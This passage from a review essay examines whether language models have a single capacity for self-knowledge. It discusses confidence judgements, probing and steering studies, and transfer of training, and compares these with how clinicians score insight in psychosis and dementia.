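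They also scrambled the questions separately for each model, keeping each confidence judgement with its result. This preserved how well each model's confidence predicted its own success but removed any agreement between models about particular questions. Except on MATH, tau was clearly higher in the scrambled data than the real data. So the models' confidence did predict their success to some extent, but mostly because they all found the same questions hard.

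On MATH, the signal came from pairs of one reasoning model, trained to work through problems at length, and one ordinary model. Median tau was 0.129 in these pairs and not significant in the others. When Moran and Whiting read the responses, they found that reasoning models often solved the problem while explaining whether they could solve it. The models' answers were therefore closer to retrospective judgements of an attempt they had just made than to prospective ones. Barkan and colleagues had avoided this problem by switching off hidden reasoning.

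Moran and Whiting say we should expect the lack of a signal between two reasoning models if both are calculating. This isn't obvious, because if one model reaches a convincing answer and the other gets stuck, the first should be more confident. A likelier reason for the missing signal may be that two strong models solve mostly the same problems, which leaves few disagreements to analyse.

### What yes/no answers can miss

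Moran and Whiting conclude that they found no evidence of significant individual self-knowledge in any subject. Their method could easily miss a small amount of it. They usually asked each question once, with the randomness in the model's output turned off, so a model that was 51 per cent sure gave the same yes as one that was 99 per cent sure. Subtracting one model's answer from another's also removes the signal they share but keeps the noise from both. For two equally variable measures:

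reliability of the difference = (average reliability − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation between them)

If two models' judgements each had a reliability of 0.8 and correlated at 0.7, the difference between them would have a reliability of only 0.33. The difference in performance would also be less reliable. If its reliability were also 0.33, a true correlation of 0.3 between the two differences would appear as 0.1. These figures are made up, but they show how a modest private signal could nearly disappear.

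To reduce the noise, Moran and Whiting chose one or two models for each set of questions and asked each model about every question 20 times. In six of seven cases, the average opinion of all the models still predicted a model's success better than its own 20 judgements did. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.750 for the average opinion and 0.622 for the model's own judgements. This resembles the finding that question difficulty predicts people's memory better than their own predictions do. But an average across many models is less noisy than one model's opinion and can draw on better-informed models. A fairer test would measure whether adding a model's own judgement to the average improves the prediction.

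The language models' explanations sometimes contained information that their final yes-or-no judgements left out. A simple statistical model using features of the question and the explanation, such as length and hedging words, predicted success better than the language model's own judgements on three of the six sets. On LegalBench, the statistical model's AUROC was 0.788, compared with 0.474 for the language model's judgements. Features of the question alone reached 0.662, so part of the advantage came from recognising hard questions. The statistical model had also learned from graded answers, which the language model had not seen.

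Ackerman's delegation experiments gave models a better chance to show self-knowledge by making them act on their uncertainty. But Moran and Whiting's results suggest that much of the weak effect he found could come from a sense of difficulty that language models share, which he didn't control for.

### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

The main evidence that models have private knowledge of themselves comes from a different kind of test, in which they predict their own behaviour. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) showed that fine-tuned models could do this better than outside observers could, as Moran and Whiting acknowledge. An advantage over outsiders is the right kind of evidence, but predicting an answer is different from knowing whether it will be correct. A model could predict that it will answer "Sydney" and still believe that Sydney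 is the capital of Australia.

Later results are mixed. Ackerman describes the success of several models in his Second Chance Game as the first report of models predicting themselves without special training, although the models may have been avoiding whichever answer seemed most obvious. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' answers to questions about language with direct measurements of their own and other models' linguistic preferences. A model's answers matched its own preferences to some extent, but no better than one would expect from how similar the models were to one another, even among large models.

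The last study shows why the outside model must closely resemble the model it predicts. If model A predicts itself better than model B predicts it, A may have private access to its own workings, or B may do worse only because it is a different sort of model. These results and the experiment in which Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did suggest that any private knowledge is limited and may depend on training.

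### From one test to several

Moran and Whiting analysed one kind of judgement, with the 20 models as the variables and the questions as the cases. The dominant factor they found therefore means that the models agree about which questions they can answer. It does not show whether stating confidence, asking for help and locating mistakes depend on one capacity. Testing that requires a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The models could agree perfectly about difficulty even if their ability to locate mistakes were unrelated to their confidence judgements.

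Nobody seems to have published a factor analysis of that kind with a full range of self-knowledge tests. Factor analyses of ordinary ability are more common. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Any study of self-knowledge will have to control for this general competence, or it may find the same factor again.

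In the closest attempt, *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tasks. Two concern metacognition. In one, models answer general questions in French and rate their confidence. In the other, they judge whether strings of letters follow a grammar and place a low or high bet on each judgement. The other tasks cover working memory, cognitive control, memory for events and social reasoning.

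Across all 13 tasks, the models' scores shared two dimensions, the first closely tied to model size. When Hou and colleagues tried to predict scores in model families they had left out of the analysis, grouping tasks under headings such as "metacognition" didn't reliably help more than grouping them at random. This is some evidence against treating the headings as separate abilities, but the result covers all five groups together, so it is little evidence about metacognition in particular. On the betting task, 37 of the 54 models always placed the same bet, which left little variation for scores on the confidence task to predict.

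Twenty models took both the atlas and the battery in which models keep or withdraw their answers, which allows a more direct comparison. Cacioli measured how well the models' stated confidence in the atlas and their decisions in the battery separated right answers from wrong ones. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.00, but with 20 models the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.44 to 0.44. Since the overall atlas scores are highly reliable, two tests of a single ability would correlate this weakly only if the battery's reliability were about 0.2 or lower. The battery could be that unreliable, because strong models made few mistakes in it, but it would then be a very poor test.

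Individual models differ in both directions. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95 per cent of its right answers in the battery, yet its stated confidence in the atlas had a respectable AUROC of 0.769. Gemma 3 12B gave usable responses in the battery, but its stated confidence was no better than chance, at 0.505. (Cacioli's corrected screening now rejects only DeepSeek-R1's choices outright and leaves four other models undecided.)

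The apparent double dissociation in these cases between stating confidence and deciding whether to keep an answer may have other explanations. DeepSeek-R1's result reflects a habit of withdrawing almost every answer, and it made only six mistakes, too few to judge how selectively it withdraws wrong answers. The two tests also used different questions, so differences in subject matter could contribute. Giving the models both tasks on the same questions, with enough mistakes in each, would separate these explanations.

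## Whether the same internal signal serves every task, and whether training transfers

Two tests can produce unrelated scores even if a model uses one internal estimate for both, because it may express that estimate well in one format and badly in another. Comparing scores can't reveal this, so researchers have looked for the estimate inside open models and trained models on one kind of self-assessment to see whether they improve at another.

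### Reading and changing a model's activity

As a model processes text, each layer of its network represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

reading = (w₁ × h₁) + (w₂ × h₂) + … + b

The h's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. The researcher chooses the weights so that the reading fits known results, such as whether the model answered each of 1,000 questions correctly, and then tests the probe on new questions. With only two activations, 3 and 1, weights of 0.2 and −0.1 and a constant of 0.1 would give a reading of 0.6. The weights also define a direction, because changing the activations in proportion to the weights raises the reading fastest.

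A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but the model may never use it. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained probes that detected almost perfectly whether a prompt had asked a large Qwen model to explain something to a researcher or to a five-year-old. Yet pushing the activations along the direction that separated the two kinds of prompt hardly changed the model's answers.

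That push is called steering. The researcher usually averages a model's activations over cases where it was confident, subtracts the average over cases where it wasn't, and adds the resulting vector v while the model works on a new question:

new activations = old activations + α × v

α sets the strength of the push on the activations, and a negative α reverses its direction. If the model abstains less as α rises, while the question and prompt stay the same, the change in activations must have caused the change in behaviour. A probe can't show that the activations cause the behaviour, because a third factor, such as the length of the question, could affect both.

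Steering can show that a direction influences a model, but not that the model normally relies on it. Researchers test for reliance by removing the direction from the activations (ablation) and checking whether the behaviour suffers. The direction may also represent more than its name suggests. If most of the confident cases used to find it were short questions, it will partly represent shortness.

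### Evidence for a shared signal

*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* (ICML 2026) is the most direct test of a shared signal. It found directions in the model's activations that tracked how uncertain the model was between the options in multiple-choice questions. The same directions carried over to other sets of questions, to the model's stated confidence and to its decisions to delegate. Steering the model along these directions changed how often it delegated.

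Ablating the directions had weaker and more selective effects. The researchers conclude that the directions are sufficient to influence delegation but not uniquely necessary for it. The model may have one main signal stored in several places, or several overlapping signals may feed the same decision. If there is only one capacity, altering the signal should shift every judgement. Results from two kinds of judgement give this some support, but neither kind involves locating a mistake.

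In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B as it chose between answering and abstaining. Their steering vector was the difference between the model's average activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 where its preference was weak. The model had answered all 50 correctly. On 500 new questions, it abstained 66.5 per cent of the time under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0 per cent under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

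This is a large causal effect, but its cause isn't obvious. Because the researchers selected questions by the gap between the model's best answer and the option to abstain, their vector may partly represent a decision to answer, not just confidence in the answer. They attribute 67 per cent of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26 per cent to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision, but they measured the shift in confidence by the same gap. A model that always picks its most probable option will abstain exactly when abstaining is more probable than its best answer, so this measure would account for much of the effect whatever the mechanism.

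Steering also affected the model's willingness to answer much more than its choice of which questions to answer. At the most cautious setting, it answered 33.5 per cent of the questions and got 59.2 per cent of those right. At the boldest, it answered 93 per cent and got 53.7 per cent of those right. If the bold setting only added questions to those the cautious model had answered, the model got about 51 per cent of the extra ones right. The cautious model was therefore declining many questions it could answer, so the effect of steering looks more like a change in caution than in monitoring.

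The researchers found that GPT-4o's confidence predicted its abstentions far better than question difficulty did. But they measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o itself answered correctly over 20 runs, so the result doesn't rule out a sense of difficulty that GPT-4o shares with other models.

In all the models the researchers analysed, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after controlling for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suggest that both measures imperfectly reflect one richer internal representation. That would support the one-capacity hypothesis, and the differences between tests would arise when the model expresses its estimate. But two separate signals that both influence the decision to abstain would produce the same result.

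*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model forms this estimate while producing its answer, before anyone has asked for a rating, and later retrieves the stored result. The stored signal contained information that token probabilities did not. Error detection also seems to draw on activity immediately after the answer, which makes a common source more plausible, though activity at one point in the text can carry several signals.

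A shared signal may come from the same parts of a network that retrieve facts, rather than from a separate monitor. In the peer-reviewed study *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) disabled parts of models' networks and compared the effects on accuracy with the effects on a probe's estimate of confidence. The same interventions mostly affected both.

### Evidence for separate signals

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and reached a very different conclusion. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both probes worked, but their directions were almost perpendicular. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed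 below 0.04 in every layer of Qwen2.5-7B.

However, most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions usually lies within about 2 ÷ √d of zero, where d is the number of dimensions. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions, that range is about ±0.033. A cosine below 0.04 therefore shows that the two probes are no more alike than random directions, but not that the model specifically keeps the two quantities apart.

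Perpendicular probes can read the same signal. Suppose two activations each contain the same correctness signal plus a little noise of their own. A probe that reads only the first activation and a probe that reads only the second have a cosine similarity of zero, but their outputs will be strongly correlated.

Miao and Ungar ran further tests that deal with much of this problem. They found ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence. Removing the accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96 to 99 per cent of its predictive power. A duplicate signal could survive this removal, as in the example of the two activations, but they also tried to predict each quantity using only the other's directions, which explained at most 5.6 per cent of the variation. So in this model, information about accuracy seems mostly separate from information about stated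 confidence.

I don't think this establishes two capacities for self-assessment. The models' stated confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, so I would expect probes trained to predict each one to find different directions. One direction may reflect how hard the question is, and the other how the model tends to answer.

How Miao and Ungar built their steering vector supports this interpretation. They asked about the same question with 11 differently worded prompts, one of which told the model to assume that it was probably wrong, and compared the model's activations when it stated high and low confidence. Comparing within one question removes the influence of difficulty, but also any information the model might have about its chances on that question. The resulting vector therefore largely controls how confident the model sounds. Steering with it changed Mistral-7B's average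 stated confidence on mathematics from 23 to 99 per cent, and a vector derived from mathematics also worked on other subjects. This is better evidence of a general response style than of general self-knowledge.

The relationship between the two directions also depended on the prompt. In a comparison based on differences in average activations, the cosine reached +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, but fell to −0.63 when it had to give a rating and then solve the problem. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any working, so the instruction itself must have caused the change. A single cosine is a poor guide to how many capacities a model has if one extra instruction can reverse its sign.

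Li, Bai and colleagues report an even finer division, with six nearly perpendicular directions in five models. The largest absolute cosine between any two directions was 0.25, and the average in each model was below 0.06. But the six directions represent whether someone is evaluating the model, how capable it is, how risky the task is, how much effort to make, who the audience is, and whether to be factual or creative. None of them represents the model's awareness of its errors.

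The researchers defined each of these by adding contrasting sentences to a prompt. For capability, one version described the model as a mathematical expert, and the other described it as a small model that often makes mistakes. A probe that separates the two detects how the prompt described the model, which may have nothing to do with what the model can do. In one 30-billion-parameter model, the probe for capability was already 90 per cent accurate in the first layer, as we'd expect if it was mostly detecting the wording.

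These directions can still be useful for steering. Pushing a 14-billion-parameter model towards "expert" raised its accuracy on school maths problems from 25 to 44 per cent, but making a model perform better is different from making it a better judge of its own performance. Before the researchers isolated the six directions, one common factor explained 68 to 97 per cent of the variation in the average differences between paired prompts. They interpret this factor as a general signal that someone has modified the prompt.

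### Information the model doesn't report

A model's activations might indicate that an answer is probably wrong while its output describes the answer as probably right. The philosophical paper *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes information that a system contains, information that it uses to determine whether to keep a conclusion, and information available to its self-assessment. Probes provide evidence of the first, steering can provide evidence of the second, and the model's own statements help to show the third.

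Agolli cites work by Orgad and colleagues in which a probe separated one model's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for asking the model whether its answer was true. Miao and Ungar draw the stronger conclusion from their own probes that a model states its confidence poorly because it fails to report information it already has. They used a probe's estimate of the model's accuracy on each question to decide how strongly to steer its stated confidence. This lowered Mistral-7B's calibration error on mathematics from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points.

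The improvement may be useful in practice, but it is weaker evidence of hidden self-knowledge than it seems. The probe learned from hundreds of graded answers, which the model didn't have when it judged itself, and the steered model in effect repeats the probe's estimate. The probe also used activations from before the model answered, so it may have detected only that some questions are hard. Orgad and colleagues' probes worked poorly on new datasets, which suggests that they too had learned something specific to particular questions.

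Agolli's argument doesn't require perfect probes. Suppose a reviewer warns an agent about 1,000 of its conclusions, and 900 of them do rest on bad reasoning. The agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each unsound one it keeps. Withdrawing everything scores 0, and keeping everything scores −800. Now suppose the process that decides what to keep can use an internal signal, which is present for 95 per cent of the sound conclusions and 5 per cent of the unsound ones. If the agent keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 sound ones and 45 unsound ones, and scores +50.

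If the agent's self-assessment can't use this signal, the agent may rate a conclusion as unjustified and still be right to keep it. In a fuller version of the example, the self-assessment is correct for 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, but wrong for 57 of the 101 that the agent rates as unjustified and keeps anyway. An agent like this would be better at choosing whether to keep an answer than at stating its confidence in the same answer.

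No one knows whether any current model works like this, as Agolli acknowledges. The signals researchers have found indicate whether an answer is correct, but not whether the reasoning behind it was sound. Researchers also haven't shown that a signal of sound reasoning guides a model's decisions after a warning but is unavailable when the model assesses itself.

### Training one judgement and testing another

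If stating confidence and comparing confidence across questions both depend on one estimate, training that improves the estimate should help with both. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with training material based on the models' consistency. They asked the models each question many times, measured the share of responses that gave the most common answer, and converted that share into a confidence score based on how often answers with a similar share were right. For comparisons, they treated the question with the more consistent answers as the correct choice.

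Training GPT-4.1-mini to rate single answers reduced its calibration error by 0.57 on average on new questions from the training subjects, and raised its AUROC by 0.17. Its accuracy hardly changed, so better answers can't explain the improvement. The gain was smaller in other subjects. On legal questions, AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.63, or to 0.66 when training also included comparisons.

Little carried over from rating to the comparison task. The results are GPT-4.1-mini's average scores across three subjects it hadn't trained on: common misconceptions, medicine and law. A score of 0.5 is chance.

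| Training | Picks the question with more consistent answers | Picks the question it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Rating single answers | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Comparing questions | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Practice at rating didn't help the model identify the question with more consistent answers. On average, the model got slightly better at identifying the question it would get right, but the gain was statistically significant only in medicine, where the score rose from 0.66 to 0.74. Practice at comparing questions didn't improve ratings either, so "no reliable transfer" is a fair summary, although the medical result suggests there may have been some.

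Training on both tasks worked best for GPT-4.1-mini. It also improved Llama-3.1-70B's ratings in new subjects, raising the average AUROC from 0.70 to 0.74, but Llama's comparisons were slightly worse than after training on comparisons alone (0.66 against 0.69 for picking the more consistent question). Steyvers and colleagues suggest that separate training teaches distinct routines, while joint training encourages partly shared representations. They acknowledge that more varied training might also help for reasons unrelated to shared representations. Another possibility is that the model had one estimate from the start and needed practice expressing it in each format.

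*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, another ICML 2026 study, found transfer where Steyvers and colleagues had found none. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to decide whether to answer a question or delegate it. After training, the model's stated confidence more closely matched its uncertainty between the answer options, even though the training had involved no confidence figures. The model's internal directions for stated confidence aligned with those for certainty about the answer, and altering relevant directions changed the stated confidence but left accuracy largely unchanged.

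The two studies may not conflict. Delegating a question and rating one's confidence both require the model to judge a single question, whereas comparing requires it to distinguish two questions and rank them. Transfer may be easier between tasks with the same structure. But the studies also used different models and training methods. In addition, the second study measured success by how well the model matched its own uncertainty, which doesn't guarantee that it can detect its errors.

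### What the models learn

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* trained models to answer a question in one session and say in another whether they knew the answer. A model earned one point for answering correctly and another for correctly predicting whether it knew the answer. If only predictions had earned points, a model could have scored perfectly by answering wrongly on purpose and always saying it didn't know.

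The researchers trained each model by making many slightly altered copies of it, testing them, and moving the model's parameters towards those of the copies that scored best. They did this instead of using the usual method, tracing an error back through the network, because the two sessions were separate. They measured the result with a version of d′ that compares how often the model says "yes, I know" when its answer is right and when it is wrong. Qwen2.5-3B's score rose from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.95 and GPT-5.2 at 0.94.

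That model's accuracy also rose, from 36 to 51 per cent, which makes its improvement harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-1.5B is a cleaner case because its d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy stayed at about 42 per cent. The researchers also report gains on new datasets, in languages other than English, and when models could reply "I don't know" instead of making a separate prediction. This last result is some evidence that training models to describe what they know also helps them act on it.

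To test whether models were just recognising familiar topics, the researchers taught them invented facts before training them in self-assessment. Monitoring improved for these facts too, although the self-assessment training did not include them. A general sense of which trivia questions are easy would not easily explain this improvement. A small share of the parameter changes accounted for most of the gains. The researchers think this may point to a specialised subnetwork, but a small change can also adjust how a model uses information from across the whole network.

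Yax, Palminteri and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, looked more closely at what such training teaches. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. The correlation between confidence and accuracy on new topics averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that the models had stated before training. (The trained figure came from a probe attached to the model, so the change of format may account for part of the difference.)

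They then compared the predictions with the models' consistency, defined as:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the answer probabilities ÷ log of the number of options)

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 if it puts all of it on one option, whether or not that option is correct. If a model gives 97 per cent of its probability to one wrong answer and 1 per cent to each of the three others, its accuracy on that question is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88. A monitor that relies on consistency will therefore give high scores to the model's confident errors, which are the ones it most needs to catch.

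On arithmetic, where the new topics closely resembled the training topics, the predictions of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On new medical topics, they followed consistency more closely (0.94 against 0.81), and the model was often confident on questions it reliably got wrong. Across models, predictions began to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to other datasets. They began to track accuracy later, and only on questions similar to those in training.

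A model trained on trivia that becomes better at judging its legal answers may therefore have learned to detect whether it would give the same answer on different attempts. This is an especially likely explanation for the gains Steyvers and colleagues found, because they trained their models on consistency directly. It could also explain the results with invented facts, since a model that has learned a fact will usually give the same answer each time. Detecting consistency is a limited form of self-knowledge, because consistency is information about the model itself, but it isn't a general ability to recognise mistakes.

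### What transfer would prove

If training a model to state its confidence also made it better at asking for help, a shared estimate of correctness would explain the improvement, but so would a shared measure of consistency, a better sense of which questions are hard, or a general habit of caution. To rule out consistency, researchers need to include questions to which the model reliably gives the same wrong answer, in addition to the usual checks for caution and question difficulty.

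A failure to transfer is just as ambiguous, because the model may have learned to express a shared signal in only one format. Probes for both tasks, fitted before and after the model is trained, could help show whether the signal is shared. The evidence would be stronger if removing a direction that one task depends on also impaired the other.

Training can also create the capacity that researchers are trying to detect. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found that instruction training and training to admit ignorance made correctness much easier to read from models' activations, but that increasing model size alone did not. Liu and colleagues list the effect of later training on metacognition among the field's open questions. If researchers find a model using one signal for two tasks only after training it on both, they have shown that one signal can serve both tasks,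 but not that it did so before the training. To show that it did, they need to steer and ablate the signal in the original model, and measure several kinds of self-assessment each time.

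## How several tests are combined into one score

Researchers who give a model several tests of self-knowledge usually want to summarise the results in one number. Clinicians have done this for decades. In psychosis, a group of conditions in which people may hallucinate or hold delusions, "insight" roughly means awareness of being ill. In *Instruments for assessing insight in psychosis*, Hazan, Tayfur and colleagues (2025) found 15 scales for measuring it, nearly all developed since the late 1980s. Every scale needs a rule for turning answers into a total, and changing the rule can change which patients seem to have insight.

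### Subtracting one rating from another

A discrepancy score compares what patients say about themselves with what someone else says or with a test result. With the Anosognosia Questionnaire-Dementia, clinicians ask a patient and a carer the same 30 questions about the patient's difficulties. According to *Resting-state networks and anosognosia in Alzheimer’s disease*, each answer scores from 0 (never) to 3 (always), so each form has a total between 0 and 90:

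discrepancy = carer's total − patient's total

If the carer's total is 50 and the patient's is 20, the discrepancy is 30, which suggests that the patient underestimates their difficulties. But a discrepancy of 0 doesn't show that the two agree, because the patient might deny ten severe memory problems and report ten severe mood problems that the carer hasn't noticed.

Overestimates and underestimates cancelled out on one measure in *Awareness of social functioning in people with dementia*, a study of 108 patients. When patients judged how much time they spent with other people, about half agreed with a relative, a quarter gave a higher estimate and a quarter gave a lower one, so the average ratings of patients and relatives hardly differed. When patients judged how well they communicated, overestimates were the most common result, and the averages differed significantly.

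A language model's overconfidence (its average confidence minus its accuracy) is also a discrepancy score. Overconfidence in one subject can therefore cancel out underconfidence in another, as partly happened in the models that Michael and colleagues tested.

Counting disagreements prevents opposite errors from cancelling out. *Altered Interplay Among Large-Scale Brain Functional Networks Modulates Multi-Domain Anosognosia* describes a questionnaire with 15 yes-or-no questions, nine about memory and six about other abilities. The score is the number of questions on which the patient and an informant disagree, so memory can contribute up to 60 per cent of the maximum. However, unless researchers also record the direction of each disagreement, a patient who reports a problem that the informant doesn't see will look unaware.

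Carers can be wrong, so some researchers compare patients' complaints with test results. *Brain functional connectivity alterations associated with neuropsychological performance*, a study of people who had had COVID-19, scores both from 0 to 3 and subtracts the complaint score from the test score. In its example, a patient who reports no memory problems (3) but does very badly on a memory test (0) scores −3, which indicates anosognosia. But the paper also describes the complaint scale as having 0, not 3, as normal. On that description, the same patient would score 0 − 0 = 0, which would indicate perfect awareness, so the direction of each scale needs checking before the scores are subtracted.

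Clinicians can also rate awareness directly. In *Anosognosia in Early- and Late-Onset Dementia and Its Association With Neuropsychiatric Symptoms*, Tondelli, Galli and colleagues (2021) used a scale with four areas: why the patient has come to the clinic, their cognitive deficits, their problems with daily activities, and how the illness is progressing. Each area scores 0 for full insight, 1 for partial insight or 2 for none. A total of 4 could mean complete unawareness in two areas or partial unawareness in all four. Tondelli and colleagues count any total above 1 as anosognosia, so complete unawareness in a single area is enough.

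### Adding up the parts of insight

In 1990, the psychiatrist Anthony David proposed that insight in psychosis has three dimensions: recognising that one has a mental illness, relabelling unusual experiences such as hearing voices as abnormal, and accepting treatment. *Insight, distress and coping styles in schizophrenia* (Cooke, Peters and colleagues, 2007) used two scales built on this model. Researchers fill in the expanded Schedule for the Assessment of Insight after an interview, while patients complete the Birchwood Insight Scale themselves.

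The Birchwood scale has eight statements, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. Four concern treatment, and two concern each of the other two dimensions. The three dimensions contribute equally to the total of 12, so each treatment statement has half the weight of any other statement. Cooke and colleagues studied outpatients, so they dropped the treatment statement "My stay in hospital is necessary" and gave the remaining three more weight, which kept the dimensions equal.

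The expanded schedule had no such clear rule. Cooke and colleagues could not tell from earlier publications how its extra questions fitted David's dimensions, and other researchers had used only the total. So they ran a factor analysis on 15 items from the two scales in 57 patients. The analysis produced four factors instead of three: awareness of illness, recognition of the need for medication, awareness of problems, and relabelling of symptoms.

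This is a small sample for 15 items, and the method forced the factors to be uncorrelated, so it can't show how separate they are. But the factors related differently to how patients coped, which a total score would have made harder to see. Patients who tended to look for something positive in their situation were less aware of their symptoms, and those who tended to distract themselves were less aware of their problems.

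The full Scale to Assess Unawareness of Mental Disorder has three general items (the illness, the need for treatment and the social consequences) and 17 items on particular symptoms, according to *The relative contributions of insight and neurocognition to intrinsic motivation in schizophrenia*. The clinician averages the awareness ratings for the symptoms a patient has, then averages the attribution ratings (whether the patient thinks the illness causes the symptom) for only the symptoms the patient is aware of. A patient who recognises one symptom out of ten can therefore get an excellent attribution score from that symptom alone.

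Michel, Baumstarck and colleagues (2013), in *Psychometric properties of the abbreviated version of the Scale to Assess Unawareness*, tested a nine-item version of the scale on 531 patients. They confirmed three factors: awareness of the illness and its treatment, awareness of "positive" symptoms such as hallucinations, and awareness of "negative" symptoms such as loss of pleasure. They scored each factor separately and averaged the three scores into an index from 0 (fully aware) to 100 (fully unaware).

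Michel and colleagues also compared two ways of scoring symptoms that a patient didn't have. The scale's developers gave an absent symptom 0 points and a symptom the patient had and knew about 1 point. Because lower scores mean more insight, someone who had never hallucinated looked more insightful than someone who hallucinated and knew it. The alternative was to treat an absent symptom as missing data and estimate a score for it from the patient's other answers. With this method, the average index for the same patients rose from 50.0 to 57.8, and the correlation between awareness of positive symptoms and a clinician's separate rating of judgement rose from 0.47 to 0.68.

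### Subtracting certainty from reflectiveness

The Beck Cognitive Insight Scale measures how people treat their own beliefs. They rate 15 statements from 0 ("do not agree at all") to 3 ("agree completely"). According to *The Italian Validation of the Beck Cognitive Insight Scale*, nine statements measure self-reflectiveness, which includes willingness to admit mistakes and listen to others, and six measure self-certainty.

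composite = self-reflectiveness − self-certainty

A person with 20 for reflectiveness and 12 for certainty has a composite of 8, as does a person with 10 and 2. The first often questions their beliefs but also feels sure of them, and the second does little of either. Such combinations would be rare if the subscales were opposite ends of one trait, but Kao and Liu (2010), in *The Beck Cognitive Insight Scale (BCIS)*, found no significant correlation between them in 180 people. *Measuring cognitive insight in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder* also describes the subscales as independent.

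Kao and Liu's Taiwanese translation shows how much can depend on a factor analysis. Kao and Liu found two factors, as in the original, but four of the 15 statements moved to the other subscale. Being willing to consider that one's beliefs are wrong now counted as certainty, and thinking that people who disagree are generally wrong counted as reflectiveness.

Suppose an open-minded person gives 3 to the two statements that moved from reflectiveness to certainty and 0 to the two that moved the other way. These answers add 6 points to the composite under the original rule but subtract 6 under the new one. A dogmatic person who gives the opposite answers loses 6 points under the original rule and gains 6 under the new one. Kao and Liu consider their version valid, but these changes make its composite hard to interpret. The statements may have moved because of subtle differences in the translation,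 or because some people agreed with statements regardless of their content.

In Kao and Liu's study, the scale did not correlate with two researcher-rated measures of clinical insight. Hazan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical and cognitive insight correlated at only 0.16. So a patient who readily questions their own beliefs may still not think they are ill.

### How many dimensions does insight have?

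The number of dimensions found depends on which questions go into the analysis. *Insight dimensions and cognitive function in psychosis* reports two dimensions among 14 measures of insight. Hazan and colleagues describe a joint analysis of four scales that found five dimensions.

| What researchers analysed | Dimensions found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Birchwood scale alone | One in one study, three in another | Hazan and colleagues |
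| Beck scale | Two: reflectiveness and certainty | Kao and Liu |
| Fourteen insight measures | Two: general awareness and attitudes to treatment | *Insight dimensions and cognitive function in psychosis* |
| Short unawareness scale | Three: illness, positive symptoms and negative symptoms | Michel and colleagues |
| Birchwood scale and expanded schedule | Four: illness, medication, problems and symptoms | Cooke and colleagues |
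| Four scales, including Beck's | Five, across clinical and cognitive insight | Hazan and colleagues |

A scale with ten questions about medication will usually produce a medication factor, but a scale with only one can't, so disagreement about the number of dimensions is weak evidence about how many mechanisms the mind has. The order of the tests can also affect how strongly their scores correlate. Hazan and colleagues cite a study in which the Birchwood scale and the Scale to Assess Unawareness of Mental Disorder correlated at 0.39 when patients took them in one order and at 0.80 in the other.

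### A common cause or a useful total

Some composite scores assume that one underlying ability causes all the results, much as a fever raises the readings of three thermometers. Psychologists call this a reflective model:

score on a test = (loading × ability) + noise

A test's loading is how strongly its score depends on the ability. If scores are standardised and their noise is independent, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, if three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the three pairs should correlate at 0.63, 0.45 and 0.35. A test that correlates with none of the others doesn't belong in the combined score. Anything that improves the ability should improve the results of every test in the score.

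Other composites, which psychologists call formative indexes, add up parts that somebody finds useful, as a cost-of-living index adds rent and food. Rent and food prices needn't rise together, and no hidden quantity has to cause both. Removing a part changes what the index measures, whereas removing one of three thermometers only makes the measurement less precise.

The one-capacity hypothesis requires a reflective measurement model, in which a single underlying capacity influences the scores on all the tests. A composite score is no evidence for this, because we can average any set of numbers. The correlations between the tests are better evidence. The three parts of the short unawareness scale correlated at 0.39 to 0.50, or roughly 0.5 to 0.6 after correcting for reliabilities of about 0.8, so they have something in common but don't measure the same thing.

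If a one-ability model fits the results of three tests, that doesn't show that a general ability causes their overlap. Three tests have three correlations, and the model has three loadings to adjust, so it can reproduce almost any three positive correlations exactly. Researchers need at least four tests before the results can clearly contradict the model.

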